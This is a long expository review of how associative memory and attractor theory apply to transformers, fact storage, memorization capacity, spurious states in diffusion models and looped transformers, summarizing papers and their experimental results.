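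Santos and colleagues proved that sparse memories of this kind can retrieve a pattern exactly in one step. For sparsemax, a pattern that is not an average of the others is a stationary point if and only if its separation Δ is at least 1/β. In the three-key example, Δ is 0.2 for the first key, so the condition holds when β is at least 5. At β = 6, sparsemax returns (1, 0) unchanged and corrects small errors in the query, whereas repeated softmax updates still lead to the midpoint. Below β = 5, sparsemax also blends the first two keys.

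To measure how common blends are, Santos and colleagues stored the MNIST training digits and used the test digits as queries. For softmax, they counted only images with a weight above 0.01. At β = 0.1, softmax ended on a single stored image for 3.5% of queries and mixed more than ten images for 85.5%. Sparsemax ended on a single image for 88.1% and mixed more than ten for 0.1%. At β = 1, the difference almost disappeared, with softmax ending on a single image for 97.8% of queries and sparsemax for 100%.

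They also designed a version that deliberately retrieves a group of patterns. In one test, the network had to decide whether a set of digits contained at least five nines. Softmax was 89.0% accurate, and a version that retrieves five patterns together was 95.1% accurate. When the set needed only one nine, softmax scored 98.4%, slightly better than all the alternatives. So whether a blend is useful depends on how many items the task requires.

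These experiments show that designers can control blending, but the exact-retrieval guarantees don't apply to standard language models, which use softmax. A sparse attention layer would also still get its patterns from the prompt. It would retrieve those tokens with less blending, but we would learn nothing from it about behaviour stored in the weights.

### Whole layers as energy steps

*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) addresses the mismatches within a layer. It gives the vector at each position an energy that depends on the earlier tokens, with one log-sum-exp term for each head. A small gradient descent step on this energy sums the outputs of all the heads and adds the result to the existing vector, as a transformer does.

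The derivation works only if each head uses one matrix for both keys and values, and another for both the query and the output. Xu and colleagues found a second energy for the feed-forward network. This energy requires the network's input and output matrices to share weights. Standard transformers learn all these matrices separately.

To test how much this restriction hurts performance, Xu and colleagues trained language models with up to a few hundred million parameters. The restricted attention layers had about half as many parameters as standard ones, and the restricted feed-forward layers had about two thirds as many. Replacing only the attention layers had a small effect on how well the models predicted text. Taking two steps in each layer instead of one improved the results, and some models with two-step attention did better than the standard version. Three or more steps did not consistently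 improve the results further. Models made entirely of the new layers performed about as well as standard ones with more parameters.

This shows that a working language model can consist of energy steps, but not that existing models do. Taking two steps is also still far from running until the state stops changing. The analogy with attractors has another gap, because the attention energy of Xu and colleagues lacks the term ½|ξ|², which keeps the state bounded in the energy of Ramsauer and colleagues. Without this term, the energy curves downward or is flat in every direction, so it has no isolated minimum where a vector could settle. Something else, such as the model's normalization of vector lengths, would have to create one.

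### Tokens that cluster

All these accounts hold the keys fixed while one query moves. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (Geshkovski et al., 2024) instead models every token as moving at once. It treats tokens as particles on a sphere and the layers of a transformer as time. Each token moves toward an average of all tokens, with softmax weights that favour those most similar to it. The model's single parameter, β, sets how strongly the weights favour similar tokens.

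In this model, similar tokens attract each other and form clusters. The clusters also attract each other, but very weakly when they are far apart. All tokens eventually collapse into one cluster, but several clusters can persist for a time that grows exponentially with β.

If the three keys from the earlier example are tokens in this model with β = 5, the first two come within one degree of each other after about 4 units of time. The third then takes about 5,000 units to join them, or tens of millions at β = 10. If one layer corresponds to roughly one unit of time, a transformer with a hundred layers would end with the tokens still in two groups. A researcher who looked only at the last layers could easily mistake these groups for the final state.

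Ramsauer and colleagues use "metastable" for a blend of several keys, where a query would stay indefinitely if the keys didn't change. Geshkovski and co-authors use it for a temporary arrangement of all the tokens, which is closer to the usual meaning in physics. A test for the first kind of state would hold the keys fixed and repeat the update. Testing for the second would mean tracking the similarity between tokens from layer to layer.

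The clustering account better captures one feature of transformers, that tokens change together from layer to layer. But its simple model leaves out feed-forward networks and separate key and value matrices, and it uses the same rule at every layer. Its clusters also consist of tokens from the current text, so, like the blends in the attention energy, they are not behaviours stored in the weights.

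## Facts and training text stored in transformer weights

Whatever a transformer recalls without help from the prompt, such as a capital city or a page of a novel, must come from its weights. The simplest account of how a matrix of weights can hold such content is the linear associative memory, which dates from the 1970s. It stores pairs of vectors, a key that represents the question and an output that represents the answer. To store a pair, the designer multiplies every entry of the output by every entry of the key and adds the resulting matrix to those of the other pairs:

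W = output₁ key₁ᵀ + output₂ key₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by a key reads the memory. In *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2024) use such matrices to model a transformer's inner layers.

Suppose a memory stores the capitals of Austria and Australia, and because the names are similar, their keys overlap: (1, 0) for Austria and (0.6, 0.8) for Australia. The outputs are (1, 0) for Vienna and (0, 1) for Canberra. The rows of W are then (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying W by Austria's key gives (1, 0.6). This is Vienna with strength 1 plus Canberra with strength 0.6, where 0.6 is the dot product of the two keys. A model that picks the strongest answer is still right, but one that samples from the softmax of these scores would answer Canberra 40% of the time.

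The leak causes a wrong answer if the competing fact is stored strongly enough. If training added Australia's fact to the matrix twice, Austria's key would retrieve (1, 1.2), and the model would answer Canberra. Several facts that share an answer can also cause this error, because their leaks add up.

### A wrong answer without an attractor

A Hopfield network also sums products of this kind, with each pattern as both key and output, but it updates its state repeatedly, while the linear memory is read only once. The linear memory's output represents a city, so it makes no sense as the next key in a memory whose keys are countries. "Canberra" is a wrong answer caused by interference, but it isn't a spurious state, because no state moved toward it under repeated updating.

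Interference can still look like an attractor, because any system that picks the highest score gives the same answer over a region of inputs, whether or not it has attractors. For example, if a researcher changes Austria's key slightly, the answer remains Canberra, much as if the key lay in a basin.

Language models make errors that resemble this kind of leak. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but answers "Chicago" if the prompt first states that the tower is not in Chicago. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (2024), tested this on 21,919 facts by putting "Do not think of" and a false answer before each question. The models then preferred the false answer much more often, and repeating the sentence strengthened the effect. Words related to the false answer also had this effect, so the models were not only copying.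 Jiang and colleagues suggest that words in the prompt act as parts of a key. This explanation fits the errors but was made after the fact, and the models tested (GPT-2, Gemma and LLaMA-2) are now several generations old.

### How many facts a matrix can hold

The number of pairs a linear memory can store depends on how the retrieved vector will be used. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) shows that for n random pairs of vectors with d entries and length 1, the average squared error of the retrieved vector is exactly (n − 1)/d. A memory that must reproduce its outputs accurately can therefore hold only a number of pairs proportional to d.

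A language model has an easier task, because it only has to pick the right token from a fixed vocabulary. With 10,000 pairs and d = 1,000, the squared error is 10, so the crosstalk is about three times as long as the correct output. But the crosstalk points in a random direction and typically changes any one token's score by only about 0.1. The correct token scores about 1, so it almost always scores highest. If the model only has to pick the right token, capacity grows almost as fast as d², the number of weights. Qiao studied matrices that some attention variants build from the prompt, but the same algebra applies to fixed weights.

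In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that if every fact has a different answer, a matrix with random keys and outputs can store a number of facts proportional to its number of weights, up to logarithmic factors. They also constructed a feed-forward network that raises the overlap between keys to a power, as Krotov and Hopfield's dense memories do. With a cubic power, the overlap of 0.6 between Austria and Australia shrinks to 0.216. Even if the Australia fact is stored at double strength, it then contributes only 0.43, so the network returns Vienna.

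In Nichani and colleagues' full task, a prompt contains a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", among irrelevant tokens. They proved that one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network can answer every question if the number of parameters in either part is roughly proportional to the number of facts. Attention finds the two relevant tokens, and either part can look up the answer. In trained models, the number of facts stored also grew linearly with the number of parameters. The theorems don't specify constants or logarithmic factors, so they don't give a number of facts per parameter.

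The same work found that a network can also give false answers because it has not yet stored a fact, rather than because of interference or attractors. In a simplified model, the network first learned which answers fit a relation and only later linked them to subjects. In between, during what Nichani and colleagues call a "hallucination" stage, the network would answer a question about France's capital with a random capital.

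Their proof about training assumed keys with no overlap, which rules out interference. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, analysed training with random, overlapping keys. They found that packing facts into fewer dimensions stores more per parameter but increases the overlap, so training needs more examples. Longer texts raise that number further, and in one regime doubling the text length quadruples it. A model can reach the best capacity with close to the minimum number of examples only when the texts are short. This proof covers just three training steps, though experiments with longer training showed similar scaling.

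### Facts in the embeddings

In these capacity results, the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) are fixed at random values and the facts are stored in the other weights. In practice, the embeddings are trained too, and Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) showed in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that they can then store the facts. A person's vector becomes a sum of vectors for birthplace, occupation and other attributes, and the feed-forward network only selects the requested one. To test this, they froze a trained feed-forward network and gave the subjects new embeddings for a different set of facts. The network could answer questions about the new facts without further training, so it had learned a general way to select attributes rather than the old facts.

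In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. The width it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. At the largest size, 4,617 parameters outside the embeddings were enough for 49,920 facts.

This does not necessarily contradict linear growth, because the model also had an embedding for each of 16,640 entities, which made up 99% of its parameters. Picking one of 16,640 answers takes 14 bits, so the facts contain about 700,000 bits. Even at 32 bits each, 4,617 parameters could hold fewer than 150,000 bits, so most of the information must be in the embeddings. When Basareh and colleagues counted all parameters, the larger models stored a nearly constant 2.0 to 2.2 bits per parameter.

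Where a model stores facts therefore depends partly on whether each subject has its own vector. Language models split many names into several tokens, so no single embedding can hold everything about a person with such a name. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a similar vector may form in the intermediate layers instead.

### Measuring memorization in bits

If a model completes a sentence from its training data, it may have memorized the sentence or made a good prediction. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this ambiguity by training models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model can't predict such a string from other strings, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorizing it.

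Morris and colleagues measured memorization through compression. A program that uses a model's predictions to compress text needs −log₂(p) bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. If a string takes 104 bits instead of 704, the model has memorized 600 bits of it. They trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random datasets of many sizes and added up the memorized bits. For each model, the total rose with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 of the 704-bit strings. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

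Other studies found lower values. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) used random sequences of ones and zeros.

| Study | Memorized material | Bits per parameter |
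|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random strings of tokens | about 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | random strings of tokens, largest model | at least 2.0 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | about 0.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | random binary sequences | 0.5 to 1 |

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter therefore does not hold for all transformers. Training time is one reason for the differences. Basareh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models stored 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times, and 2 bits after 1,000 times. A Hopfield network at its limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron stores about a quarter of a bit per distinct weight.

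### When the data exceed the capacity

When a model is trained on more random strings than it can hold, the total number of bits it memorizes stays at its maximum, so the average per string falls. Morris and colleagues trained models on passages of real web text with all duplicates removed. A model's predictions on new text got worse as the amount of training text approached its capacity, then improved rapidly once the text exceeded it. They suggest that a model that can no longer store passages separately has to use the same information for many of them, which leads it to learn general patterns.

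Exact recall also depended on the size of the training dataset. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. With large datasets, the success rate fell to almost exactly the rate for passages the model had never seen, so a correct completion was no longer evidence of memorization.

This partly resembles the way prototypes replace individual examples in an overloaded Hopfield network. Diffusion models show a related change, from reproducing memorized images to generating new ones. But a Hopfield network with random patterns and Hebbian weights abruptly loses all its memories at its capacity limit, while an overloaded transformer still stores as many bits as before.

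Two differences help explain this. Unlike Hebb's rule, a transformer's training can favour some items over others. The abrupt loss in the Hopfield network also depends on feedback between its neurons. A memory that is read in a single step has no such feedback, so its errors increase gradually as the load grows.

One result that looks like a sudden collapse comes from adapters that had not finished learning. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, several adapters were measured as having memorized zero bits of the largest dataset after 16,000 training steps. One was still learning the overall statistics of random tokens and had reduced the size of an unseen string from 1,068 bits to about 840. The measure counts a string only once its size falls below 704 bits, so partial progress appeared as zero.

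Morris and colleagues found where the behaviour changed by comparing the size of the data with the capacity they had measured. They didn't need an energy function or attractors, and the Hopfield limit would have given the wrong number.

### Which texts a model keeps

A model with 8 billion parameters and a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter could store about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its capacity would be about 0.002 bits per training token. It can't memorize most of its training text, but it has room for selected passages. A book of 100,000 tokens would use less than 0.01% of this capacity even at 17 bits per token, which is enough to specify a random choice from a vocabulary of about 130,000.

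Repetition and model size largely determine which passages a model memorizes. Nguyen and colleagues cite measurements in which memorization rose with the logarithm of both. They also cite studies in which commercial models reproduced much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given its first few words. These results are compatible with Morris and colleagues' finding that average passages are not memorized, because that study removed duplicates, while a famous book appears online many times.

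Larger models also need fewer repetitions, which greater capacity alone doesn't explain. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, some of which appeared far more often than others. The models needed fewer presentations to memorize the rarer sequences, which they tended to learn later, after they had become better at memorizing. Halfway through another experiment, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered faster than it had risen at the start. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some new sequences after seeing them once.

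If this also holds for language models, removing duplicates from the training data would protect large models less than small ones. An attacker might also need to plant only a few copies of a text for a model to store it.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to attention. In their one-layer models, attention learned to summarize the start of any sequence in a way that identified the sequence. When a simple classifier had to tell which of 1,000 new sequences the model was processing, it was over 80% accurate using the attention output and less than 50% accurate using the feed-forward output. The feed-forward network could then associate the summary with the sequence's continuation.

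A simulation reproduced the faster relearning with a dense associative memory. This memory compares a short summary, used as the query, with stored sequences and predicts the next bit from their softmax-weighted vote. The memory was an explicit list with room for 3,000 entries, and the training set had only 500 sequences, so different sequences never had to share weights. The simulation therefore can't show what happens under overload or whether spurious states appear.

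### Locating and removing memorized text

The experiment with replaced sequences also gives evidence about where the models stored the sequences. By the end of training, the one-layer models had forgotten the first set. Nguyen and colleagues then restored the feed-forward weights from before the switch and kept the newer attention weights. Accuracy on the first set rose above chance without retraining, so the feed-forward weights contained information about particular sequences.

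This seems to conflict with Ravfogel and colleagues' finding that facts were in the embeddings, but a binary sequence has only two kinds of token, and their embeddings can't hold thousands of sequences. Both results locate content in a whole component without identifying the individual weights that hold one item.

Anyone who knows an item's key and output can easily remove it from a linear memory. Subtracting both copies of Australia's fact from W makes Austria's key return exactly (1, 0), so the leak disappears too. But in a trained transformer, nobody has a list of the keys, and the weights are not a simple sum of known products. Ravfogel and colleagues describe research that edits facts by changing specific weights, often on the view that feed-forward layers store facts. If the relevant information is in the embeddings, changing the feed-forward layers may leave it there.

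Deleting a passage also differs from changing a fact, because the model predicts a passage one token at a time and can easily guess some of those tokens from general knowledge of the language. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, further training on other data erased the entire first set of sequences, so it doesn't offer a way to remove one chosen passage and keep the rest.

### Treating training passages as attractors

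Linear memories explain storage without attractors, but in *Beyond Scaling Laws* (2024), Niu and colleagues make the stronger claim that a transformer's training samples are attractors. They model each transformer block as an approximate search for the nearest stored sample and combine the blocks into one energy function. They assume that the training samples are well-separated fixed points and that new text starts in the basin of one of them.

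Both assumptions are doubtful for language models, because real text is full of near-duplicates and an ordinary transformer doesn't apply one map repeatedly. The second assumption also excludes spurious states, since every new text leads to a stored sample, so the theory can't predict when unintended states will appear.

One of its results is that the number of parameters needed for memorization grows at most with the square of the amount of data. In a Hebbian Hopfield network, the number of weights does grow with the square of the number of patterns to be stored, but Morris and colleagues found that transformers need only about twice as many parameters to memorize twice as much random data. This linear growth is within the upper limit, which is too loose to guide the choice of model size.

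The theory also gives a minimum training loss of about 1 under certain conditions. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a loss of 1 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 37%. Niu and colleagues compared this minimum with the losses of GPT-2 trained on different amounts of data and of small transformers trained on 2 million tokens. But transformers that completely memorize a small set of random strings have a loss close to zero, so the minimum is not a general property of memorization. A loss near 1 on ordinary text is weak evidence for the theory, because much of language is hard to predict anyway.

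A later version of *Beyond Scaling Laws* adds NeuralDB, a method that can edit 10,000 facts in a model. Successful editing doesn't show that facts are fixed points, since an editor can also change a linear memory that has no fixed points. One could test this directly by giving a model slightly altered versions of a memorized passage and measuring whether their hidden states move closer together from layer to layer, compared with those of similar passages the model has not memorized.

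## Diffusion models: spurious states between memorization and generalization

Niu and colleagues assumed that a transformer's training samples are attractors. Researchers could directly check whether this holds for autoencoders, which are simpler networks that learn to reproduce their input, so each output can serve as the next input. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) trained autoencoders until the error was almost zero and then repeatedly fed each output back in.

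A training image that the network reproduces perfectly is a fixed point, but it is an attractor only if the network also shrinks small deviations from it. To test this, Radhakrishnan and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of the network's Jacobian matrix at each training image, which measure how much the network stretches or shrinks deviations. An image is an attractor if every eigenvalue is below 1 in size, and a single one above 1 makes it unstable. The matrix has thousands of eigenvalues even for a small photograph, but all 500 photographs used to train a ten-layer network were attractors. The network could restore many damaged photographs, and in the failures the paper shows, it settled on a similar training photograph instead.

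An autoencoder can fit its training examples without storing them all as attractors. One with six hidden layers of 512 units stored 12 of 100 handwritten digits as attractors, while one with 31 such layers stored 99. Attractors may also not be apparent after a single pass. Another autoencoder, which had learned 2,000 digits, could return a new digit almost unchanged after one pass, but repeated passes turned it into a training digit.

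Radhakrishnan and colleagues looked for spurious attractors in the network trained on 500 photographs by starting it from 40,000 new photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and found none. If one new photograph in 10,000 had led to a spurious attractor, this search would have had only a 2% chance of missing it. Other autoencoders in the study did have spurious attractors, but it gives no rule for when they appear. Later work on diffusion models looked for such a rule by varying the amount of training data.

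### From noise to an image

A diffusion model uses a neural network trained to remove random noise from images, in amounts ranging from barely visible to overwhelming. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise. The network estimates which direction leads toward a cleaner image, and the program takes a small step that way. They repeat this at gradually lower noise levels, often hundreds of times.

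The link to associative memory comes from asking what a perfect network would learn from a finite training set. If the noise has variance v, the noisy versions of one training image form a bell curve around it, and the distribution of all noisy images is the average of these curves. Apart from a constant, the corresponding energy is

E(x) = −2v log Σ exp(−|x − image|² / 2v)

where the sum runs over the training images. This is the energy of a dense associative memory with the training images as stored patterns and the noise level as temperature. Ambrogioni's *In Search of Dispersed Memories* (2024) had already described the correspondence. Unlike the keys in an attention head, these patterns come from the training data, so they do not change from one generated image to the next.

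As with similar keys in attention, two training images have a single minimum between them when the noise is high enough. If the images are the numbers −1 and 1, this minimum lies at 0 and splits in two once the standard deviation of the noise falls below 1. At 0.5, each minimum is within 0.001 of one of the training images. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, give a merged minimum of this kind as their theoretical example of a spurious state.

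However, generation ends with almost no noise, and at that noise level the ideal energy has minima only at the training images, unless some are nearly identical. A network that learned this energy perfectly would therefore produce only copies. If a real model's finished images include spurious states, they must come mainly from errors in learning this energy, and the formula does not describe those errors.

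"Attractor" also has a slightly weaker meaning here than in a Hopfield network. A diffusion model applies the same network at every step, but the network also receives the noise level as an input, so the landscape changes from step to step. In practice, a stable state of a diffusion model is an image that many different noisy starting images lead to.

### Training on more and more data

Pham and colleagues first tested the idea on points from a circle of radius 1. After training on two points, a small diffusion model generated points close to those two. With nine training points, some of the generated points gathered where there was no training point. With 1,000, the generated points spread around the whole circle.

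The last case agrees with the ideal energy for infinitely many training points, which at low noise is approximately (R − 1)² at a distance R from the centre. This energy does not depend on the angle, so no point on the circle attracts the state more than its neighbours do. With nine training points, the ideal energy explains little of the landscape. Pham's 2026 thesis, which revises the study, shows this landscape at a noise variance of 0.00001, where two training points would merge only if they were within about 0.006 of each other. The extra minima therefore come from how the network fills the gaps between training points.

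For images, Pham and colleagues used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and LSUN-Church (photographs of churches). For each dataset, they trained 38 models on subsets ranging from two images to the full set. They then generated four times as many images from each model as it had seen in training, and sorted these by their nearest neighbours.

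| Label | Close match in the training set | Close match among the other generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized | yes | usually |
| Spurious | no | yes |
| Generalized | no | no |

Many starting points lead to the same attractor, so the model should produce the same image more than once. In a flat region of the landscape, it should almost never produce exactly the same image twice. One of the spurious images, which the model generated repeatedly, was a shirt with a single sleeve. The training set contained shirts with two sleeves and shirts with none, but no match for this one.

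On all four datasets, models trained on small sets generated mostly copies of training images, while those trained on large sets generated mostly new images. Spurious images were most common at intermediate sizes and became rare again as the training set grew. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, they peaked at only about 4% of generated images.

The position of the peak depended on the size of the model:

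| Dataset | Model parameters | Training images at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.9 million | 2,568 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.7 million | 5,862 |
| LSUN-Church | 27.4 million | 4,862 |
| LSUN-Church | 109.7 million | 6,086 |

This supports the idea that spurious states appear when a model runs out of room for separate memories. But the ideal energy doesn't depend on model size, so it can't be used to predict any of these numbers. The peak also didn't move in proportion to the number of parameters. Quadrupling the parameters moved it by a factor of 2.3 for CIFAR-10 and only 1.25 for churches. Researchers could therefore use associative memory theory to predict spurious states somewhere between copying and novelty, but they had to find the training set size by experiment.

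Behaviour beyond the peak also differs from the classical theory. An overloaded Hopfield network with random patterns is left with spin-glass states, whereas an overloaded diffusion model produces a continuous range of new images. The closest parallel in Hopfield networks is the formation of prototypes from many similar patterns, which also depends on structure in the data.

### Repeated outputs as a detector

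Earlier researchers had treated repetition as a sign of memorization. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to generate 500 images for each of 350,000 captions. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they predicted that the model had memorized the image, then compared it with the training data. They found 94 training images this way, by their distance measure. A repeated image with no counterpart in the training data would have been a false alarm in that study, but Pham and colleagues would call it a spurious state.

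Unlike the stability ratio for Hopfield networks, the duplicate test doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it does require the training set and a great many outputs. Testing a model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images means generating 200,000 images and making about 30 billion comparisons. Stable Diffusion's training set had 160 million images, so the same ratio of outputs to training images would require 640 million outputs. Pham and colleagues considered the full analysis intractable at that scale.

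Searching for spurious states with less computation may be possible. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion can produce memorized images in a single denoising step, while other prompts give only a blur after one step. Checking whether the same sharp edges appear from four different starts took about 2,000 times less computation than the method of Carlini and colleagues. Webster developed this check to find copies of training images, so separating those copies from spurious states would still require a comparison with the training set.

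The number of detected spurious images also depends on how many images the model generates, because an attractor that appears only once looks like a new image. When Pham and colleagues doubled the number of outputs at the CIFAR-10 peak, the spurious share rose from 4% to about 6%. If all spurious attractors were equally likely to appear, these figures would imply a true share of roughly 8%, twice what the original test detected. But a larger sample also contains more chance resemblances, and these alone would raise the share.

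Whether two images count as a match is partly a human judgement. Pham and colleagues plotted the distances between nearest neighbours, which usually formed two groups, and placed a threshold between the groups. For Fashion-MNIST, the two groups of distances between generated images were less distinct. They chose thresholds separately for each training set size, looked at borderline images, and lowered a threshold if the categories resembled each other too much.

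Carlini and colleagues had shown that a fixed threshold can fail on CIFAR-10. Even with a very strict threshold on pixel differences, most matches were plain blue skies and green landscapes that were not copies. They also tried measures closer to human perception, but none worked reliably with a fixed threshold. Pham and colleagues used a perceptual measure for the colour photographs and tuned the thresholds by hand.

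If the threshold for matching a training image is too strict, imperfect copies count as spurious. This is a particular risk near the peak, where the model is just losing its ability to make exact copies. If the threshold for matching another generated image is too loose, ordinary new images count as spurious.

### Basins and curvature

Measuring basins is a way to check these labels, because a chance resemblance between two outputs should not make either one stable. Pham and colleagues added noise to a generated image, let the model remove it and tested whether the original came back. They made 20 noisy copies at each noise level and raised the level until fewer than 80% returned. They took the basin's radius to be the distance between the original image and the noisiest copies that still returned.

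Memorized images generally had the largest basins, followed by spurious images, and generalized images had much smaller ones. As the training set grew, the basins of memorized images shrank toward the size of the spurious ones. These measurements are the best evidence that many spurious images are attractors, although they used the clearest examples of each type, up to 512 per model.

The study reports basin volumes, which greatly exaggerate differences in radius. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a 1% larger radius gives a volume about 10¹³ times larger. The study also calculates these volumes as if each basin were a ball, but in a dense associative memory a basin can be wide in most directions and narrow in a few.

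Measuring curvature takes less computation because it requires neither a search for duplicates nor a long run of the model. The researchers moved an image slightly in many random directions and recorded how the network's correction changed. Any displacement produces a strong correction in a narrow dip, while some displacements produce almost none on a flat stretch. For digits and churches, memorized images had the sharpest curvature, generalized images had the flattest, and spurious images lay in between at many training set sizes. For CIFAR-10, the three types overlapped heavily throughout the transition, so curvature alone can't identify spurious states reliably.

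On CIFAR-10, the spurious images had lower estimated energy during the transition than either of the other two types, much as spin-glass states have lower energy than the memories in a moderately loaded Hopfield network. The estimate adds up the network's corrections along a path from each image to a reference image. A neural network's corrections need not be the slope of an energy function, so the result can depend on the path. Changing the reference image altered the values slightly but not the overall trend.

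### Weaker evidence from Stable Diffusion

For Stable Diffusion, Pham and colleagues measured the curvature of a few handpicked examples. Images that looked like exact copies had the sharpest curvature, varied images had the flattest, and the candidates for spurious states were in between. Given the overlap on CIFAR-10, intermediate curvature is weak evidence of a spurious state. Each candidate also reappeared from different random starts, but with the same prompt every time, and a specific prompt already narrows the range of possible images.

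The candidates included a room whose rug differed in colour and pattern from the one in the prompt's training image. Pham and colleagues took the prompts for their memorized and spurious candidates from earlier work by Webster. He explained such images as "template verbatims", which are copies of a training image that vary only in a fixed region, such as the carpet. Many come from online shops that reuse one photograph of a room for dozens of carpet colours. The same prompt can produce several versions, so Webster searched the whole dataset for matches, not just the prompt's own image.

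A room with the "wrong" rug may therefore be a memorized copy of another training image. If its rug matches none of the catalogue pictures, the model may have merged many near-duplicates into something like a prototype, and it would be right to call the output spurious. Comparing the output with the entire series of pictures could show which happened. Webster also found 21 templates in Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data, so ordinary duplicate removal doesn't eliminate templates.

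### Do spurious states cause generalization?

Pham and colleagues call spurious states the first signs of a model's ability to generalize, though the thesis presents a causal role for them only as a plausible interpretation. The theory assumes that the network is large enough and trained for long enough to fit the training data exactly, but in the experiments spurious states also occur when this condition is not met. The researchers do not claim that these states are mixtures of particular training images.

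Training time offers another explanation. As Pham recounts, Bonnaire and colleagues found that diffusion models start to produce good images after a training time that doesn't depend on dataset size, but start to memorize only after a time proportional to it. A model trained on more data can therefore avoid memorization simply because its training ends before memorization begins.

The experiments with growing datasets do not rule this out. Every CIFAR-10 model received 500,000 updates, generally with 128 images each, regardless of the size of its training set, so adding data also reduced the training per image. Training used each image about 10,900 times at the peak, where the set had 5,862 images, but only 1,280 times with all 50,000. Repeating the experiment with a fixed number of uses per image would show whether the peak stays in the same place. Pham leaves the effect of training time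 to future work.

The thesis also discusses Kamb and Ganguli, who explain new images by "patch mixing", in which a model combines local pieces of different training images. The shirt with one sleeve could have formed this way, with each side taken from a different shirt. Patch mixing explains what a new image is made of, and Pham regards it as complementary to the attractor account, which explains why the model returns to the same new image. But patch mixing can also produce images that never repeat, so a model could generalize this way without passing through spurious states.

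Pham suggests monitoring spurious states during training as an early warning of memorization, and adding data or stopping when they become common. This use doesn't require spurious states to play a causal role. The proposal would need a second measurement, because spurious states are rare both in a model that generalizes well and in one that copies almost everything.

### The role of attention

None of these results clearly depends on attention. The image models were U-Nets, networks built mainly from convolutions (filters that process small neighbourhoods of an image), with an attention block at one resolution. The researchers did not report removing this block, so its contribution is unknown. But the model for the circle had no attention and still produced spurious states, and the autoencoders that stored images as attractors were fully connected, convolutional or recurrent networks. These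 attractors therefore arise from training a network to reproduce or clean up data and then applying it repeatedly, not from the resemblance between attention and memory retrieval.

Some diffusion models generate text by starting from random tokens and repeatedly replacing them. A language model that writes one token after another is not trained or used this way. Pham trained text diffusion models with 24 million to 384 million parameters on increasing amounts of text, then tested whether they could restore sentences in which some tokens had been changed. With little training data, the models restored training sentences perfectly but changed even the undamaged words of unseen sentences. With much more data, they restored the same share of tokens in training and unseen sentences.

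The recovery rates don't fully support Pham's conclusion that the unseen sentences have become attractors. The rates for training and unseen sentences became equal partly because the models got worse at restoring training sentences. In one example, a model trained on a large dataset kept some of the original words and changed the rest, producing a new sentence. A sentence is an attractor only if the model restores all of it, so a high share of restored tokens is not enough to show that it is one.

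## Looped transformers: wrong answers as stable fixed points

Unlike an ordinary transformer, a looped transformer applies the same block of layers, F, at every step. If z is its hidden state and x the input, each step is

z_new = F(z, x)

A looped transformer's input stays the same during a run, so the model applies the same map at every step, and the terms "fixed point", "attractor" and "basin" apply in their exact sense. However, each input gives a different map with its own attractors and basins, and the model may not have an energy function, so its state can also cycle or wander instead of settling at a fixed point.

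Researchers have studied this mainly with puzzles that have one right answer, because a program can then check every end state. They call a fixed point "spurious" if it gives a wrong answer. The usual definition is a fixed point that nobody stored, which would include even the right answer to a new puzzle.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a looped transformer with 27 million parameters. One of its tests is Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard 9 × 9 Sudoku puzzles. The model reads the 81 cells as tokens and outputs a digit for every cell at once. It learns from 1,000 puzzles and altered versions of them.

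The model has two modules of four transformer layers each. The low-level module updates its part of the state at every step, and the high-level module updates the other part at every second step. Two of these two-step rounds make up a segment, which serves as F. After each segment, the model can produce an answer, and a small output layer determines whether it stops. By default, the model runs for at most 16 segments.

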